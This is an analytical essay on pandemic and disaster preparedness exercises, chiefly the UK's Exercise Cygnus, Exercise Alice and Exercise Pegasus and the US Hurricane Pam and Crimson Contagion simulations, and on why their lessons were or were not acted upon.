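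The UK government rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, held on 18–20 October 2016 (Public Health England, *Annex B*, 2020). Many emergency exercises are tabletop exercises, in which officials only talk through their response. Cygnus was more elaborate, with more than 950 participants and four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus had already spread too far for participants to practise containing it. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, took part.

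Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) found that some organisations were planning in isolation and did not understand what a pandemic affecting half the population would do. The national plan was spread across the 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents. The report's main conclusion was that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of its 22 detailed lessons concerned the support that social care would have to provide if hospitals moved patients out to free beds, which became a serious problem in spring 2020.

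In February 2017 a ministerial committee under the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed the results. It agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. These ideas would have been the most useful against COVID-19, but officials left all three out of the work plan for the new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. The committee never met again.

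By January 2020 officials had drafted an emergency bill and completed some of the work on excess deaths. They had not reviewed the 2011 strategy or finished planning how to expand health and social care. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Scotland, which kept its own list, had 8 of 22 incomplete when the pandemic began.

Several witnesses blamed the delays to the pandemic work on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The readiness board did not meet for a year from November 2018 while officials worked on Yellowhammer. But this explains only part of the delay, because the pandemic work was already about a year late by April 2018. In 2017, the head of the government's emergency planning office had warned that the health department was not giving the work enough resources. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister,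 argued that Yellowhammer also helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response.

A smaller exercise, Exercise Alice, had come much closer to the real event. In February 2016, officials in London considered an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The simulation started with three patients and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan for increasing testing capacity, a briefing on South Korea's experience, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone. It completed some in part, but never produced the briefing or the quarantine plan.

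### What the inquiry concluded about relying on one scenario

Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She thought influenza belonged at the top of the list, but that leaving out a coronavirus pandemic was a fundamental error because SARS and MERS had made one foreseeable. The choice of scenario shaped what the country bought and practised. Officials could already trace the contacts of a few Ebola or MERS patients, but nobody planned to do this for thousands of people, because officials expected only influenza to spread that widely and did not expect to stop it.

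Hancock thought this last assumption did much more harm than the focus on influenza. He has an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but he is probably right. If planners had prepared for a coronavirus but still treated mass infection as inevitable, they would have had no more use for large-scale testing than they did when planning for influenza. A plan for slowing the spread of influenza would have been useful in 2020, even though the virus was different. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock, but said that a government also needs a practical plan for when everything else fails.

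Hallett writes that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the pandemic arrived, and then improvised. Britain went into its first lockdown in March 2020 with no guidelines for when to impose one, no clear idea of what it would achieve and no estimate of its costs. The Treasury had made no economic plan for a pandemic, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, said that no Western treasury had planned for a whole population being asked to stay at home for months. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found similar gaps in plans for employment support and disrupted schooling, according to City AM's *Government ‘did not act on warnings’ from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit*.

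Hallett recommended replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. She also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, objected that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Staff capacity is a real constraint, since five scenarios for each of 95 risks would make 475. But the government could limit the extra scenarios to the few risks that might kill hundreds of thousands of people.

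The advice on likelihood is harder to accept. Hallett is right that officials shouldn't ignore a disaster because its probability is low or unknown. But if they rank dangers by impact alone, they will fund the one with the most frightening story, as happened when an opponent added a laboratory leak to the health ministry's table of pandemic policies. It would be better to show the range of possible likelihoods on the grid and list separately the dangers that nobody can yet place on it.

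### The government's response and Exercise Pegasus

In its formal reply, the UK government (2025) broadly agreed with the recommendations. It had already set up a single cabinet committee for resilience and promised a large national exercise every year for four years. It declined to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, but gave the Cabinet Office a bigger role in the most catastrophic risks.

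In 2022 officials replaced "pandemic influenza" with a generic pandemic and listed variations, including a coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection. But the main scenario still has half the population falling ill and 2.5 per cent of those people dying, as in the 2011 influenza strategy. It also still assumes that nothing the government does slows the disease. The 2026 guide again uses the 50 per cent figure, with a warning that the real share could be higher or lower. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), a separate assessment by health officials, goes further and has a worst-case scenario for each health hazard.

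The first big test of the new arrangements was Exercise Pegasus in the autumn of 2025, the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums took part, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Ministers told the UK Parliament that enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

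Pegasus corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and including the early weeks when containment might still work. It still covered only one disease, but the government says the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and modes of transmission. Officials once believed something similar about influenza. The claim is more plausible this time if the lessons concern measures that many diseases require, such as testing capacity and border checks.

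In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the exercise's final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and the post-exercise report in the winter, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. The interim findings went into a new pandemic strategy, which replaced the 2011 one in March 2026. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports about £1 billion of investment to support it. This is faster than anything that followed Cygnus. But writing lessons down, as was also done after Cygnus, does not ensure that anyone acts on them, so the post-exercise report will be most useful if it names who must do what and by when.

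### Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion

Two American exercises took place shortly before disasters that resembled them. In July 2004, officials from Louisiana and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, spent five days working through an imaginary Hurricane Pam. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans. In 2019, the US health department simulated an influenza pandemic in Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that ended in August. The first reports of COVID-19 came from China that December.

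| | Hurricane Pam | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| What officials imagined | A slow hurricane pushes water over the levees around New Orleans, and more than 60,000 people die | Travellers bring a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die |
| What happened | Floodwalls broke as well as overflowing, and fewer than 2,000 people died | A coronavirus spread from China and killed more than a million Americans |
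| What officials did | They drafted a plan for rescue and emergency medical sites, and responders used parts of it | They wrote a draft report in October 2019 |
| What remained undone | Arrangements to get people without cars out of the city | Clear federal leadership and enough masks and other protective equipment |

The planners of the Hurricane Pam exercise predicted the flooding more accurately than the number of deaths. They assumed that only about a third of the population would leave before the storm, but most people left before Katrina in 2005. Many of those left behind had no transport, and the exercise had concentrated on rescuing people after the storm. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly implemented the exercise's lessons. Follow-up workshops had run late, partly for lack of money, and some took place only weeks before Katrina.

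Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza pandemic, but it exposed many of the problems that later arose with COVID-19. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble working out how to request supplies. *The New York Times* published details of the draft report in March 2020. The White House cited an executive order on better influenza vaccines as part of its response to the exercise, but this could do little against a coronavirus. Even if the government had accepted every finding in October 2019, it would not have had time to build mask factories by January 2020, although it could have settled which agency was in charge.

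### Telling the failures apart

These cases are often told as one story about ignored warnings, but they include different failures, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Clearest case | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials rehearsed the wrong scenario | Cygnus, which began after the virus had spread | Carrying out every lesson would still have left out something essential |
| The scenario was right, but nobody followed it up | Alice, with its coronavirus and its unassigned actions | The necessary step was already on the list |
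| Officials had a plan and did not use it | The 2011 influenza strategy | People improvised although a written plan existed |

An exercise can fail in more than one way. If Britain had completed all 22 lessons from Cygnus, it would have had better plans for care homes and crowded hospitals, but still no system for mass testing. Hallett's judgement that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had acted on past exercises is convincing mainly because she includes Alice and the exercises that followed SARS among them.

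Not using a plan is a failure only if the plan was good. By 2020 the government had reason to think the influenza strategy would lead to an unacceptable number of deaths, so dropping it may have been the right decision. Officials' mistake was not preparing an alternative years earlier, when they could have. A plan can also go unused because the people in charge have never read it. Participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

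There is little direct evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. In a 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises, Elena Skryabina and colleagues found evidence that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in plans, but most of the studies did not follow people into a real emergency. Exposing a gap helps only if somebody then closes it. Hallett found that in Britain the exercises and reports had become ends in themselves, and the same problems turned up from 2003 to 2016.

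The famous exercises are also a biased sample, as Shell's scenarios are, because nobody holds an inquiry into the unfinished lessons of an exercise for a disaster that never happened. Leaving 14 of 22 lessons incomplete may be normal for a government exercise, even though it looks terrible after COVID-19. Successes are also easy to forget. Britain screened travellers and traced contacts during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, and its three cases infected nobody else in the country. People would remember Operation Yellowhammer differently if Britain had left the European Union without a deal and then had no pandemic.

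The annual exercises that the British government has promised could provide a fairer sample. If officials published, two years after each exercise, which lessons they had implemented and which they had dropped, outsiders could learn how often lessons are usually implemented without relying only on exercises that were examined after a disaster.
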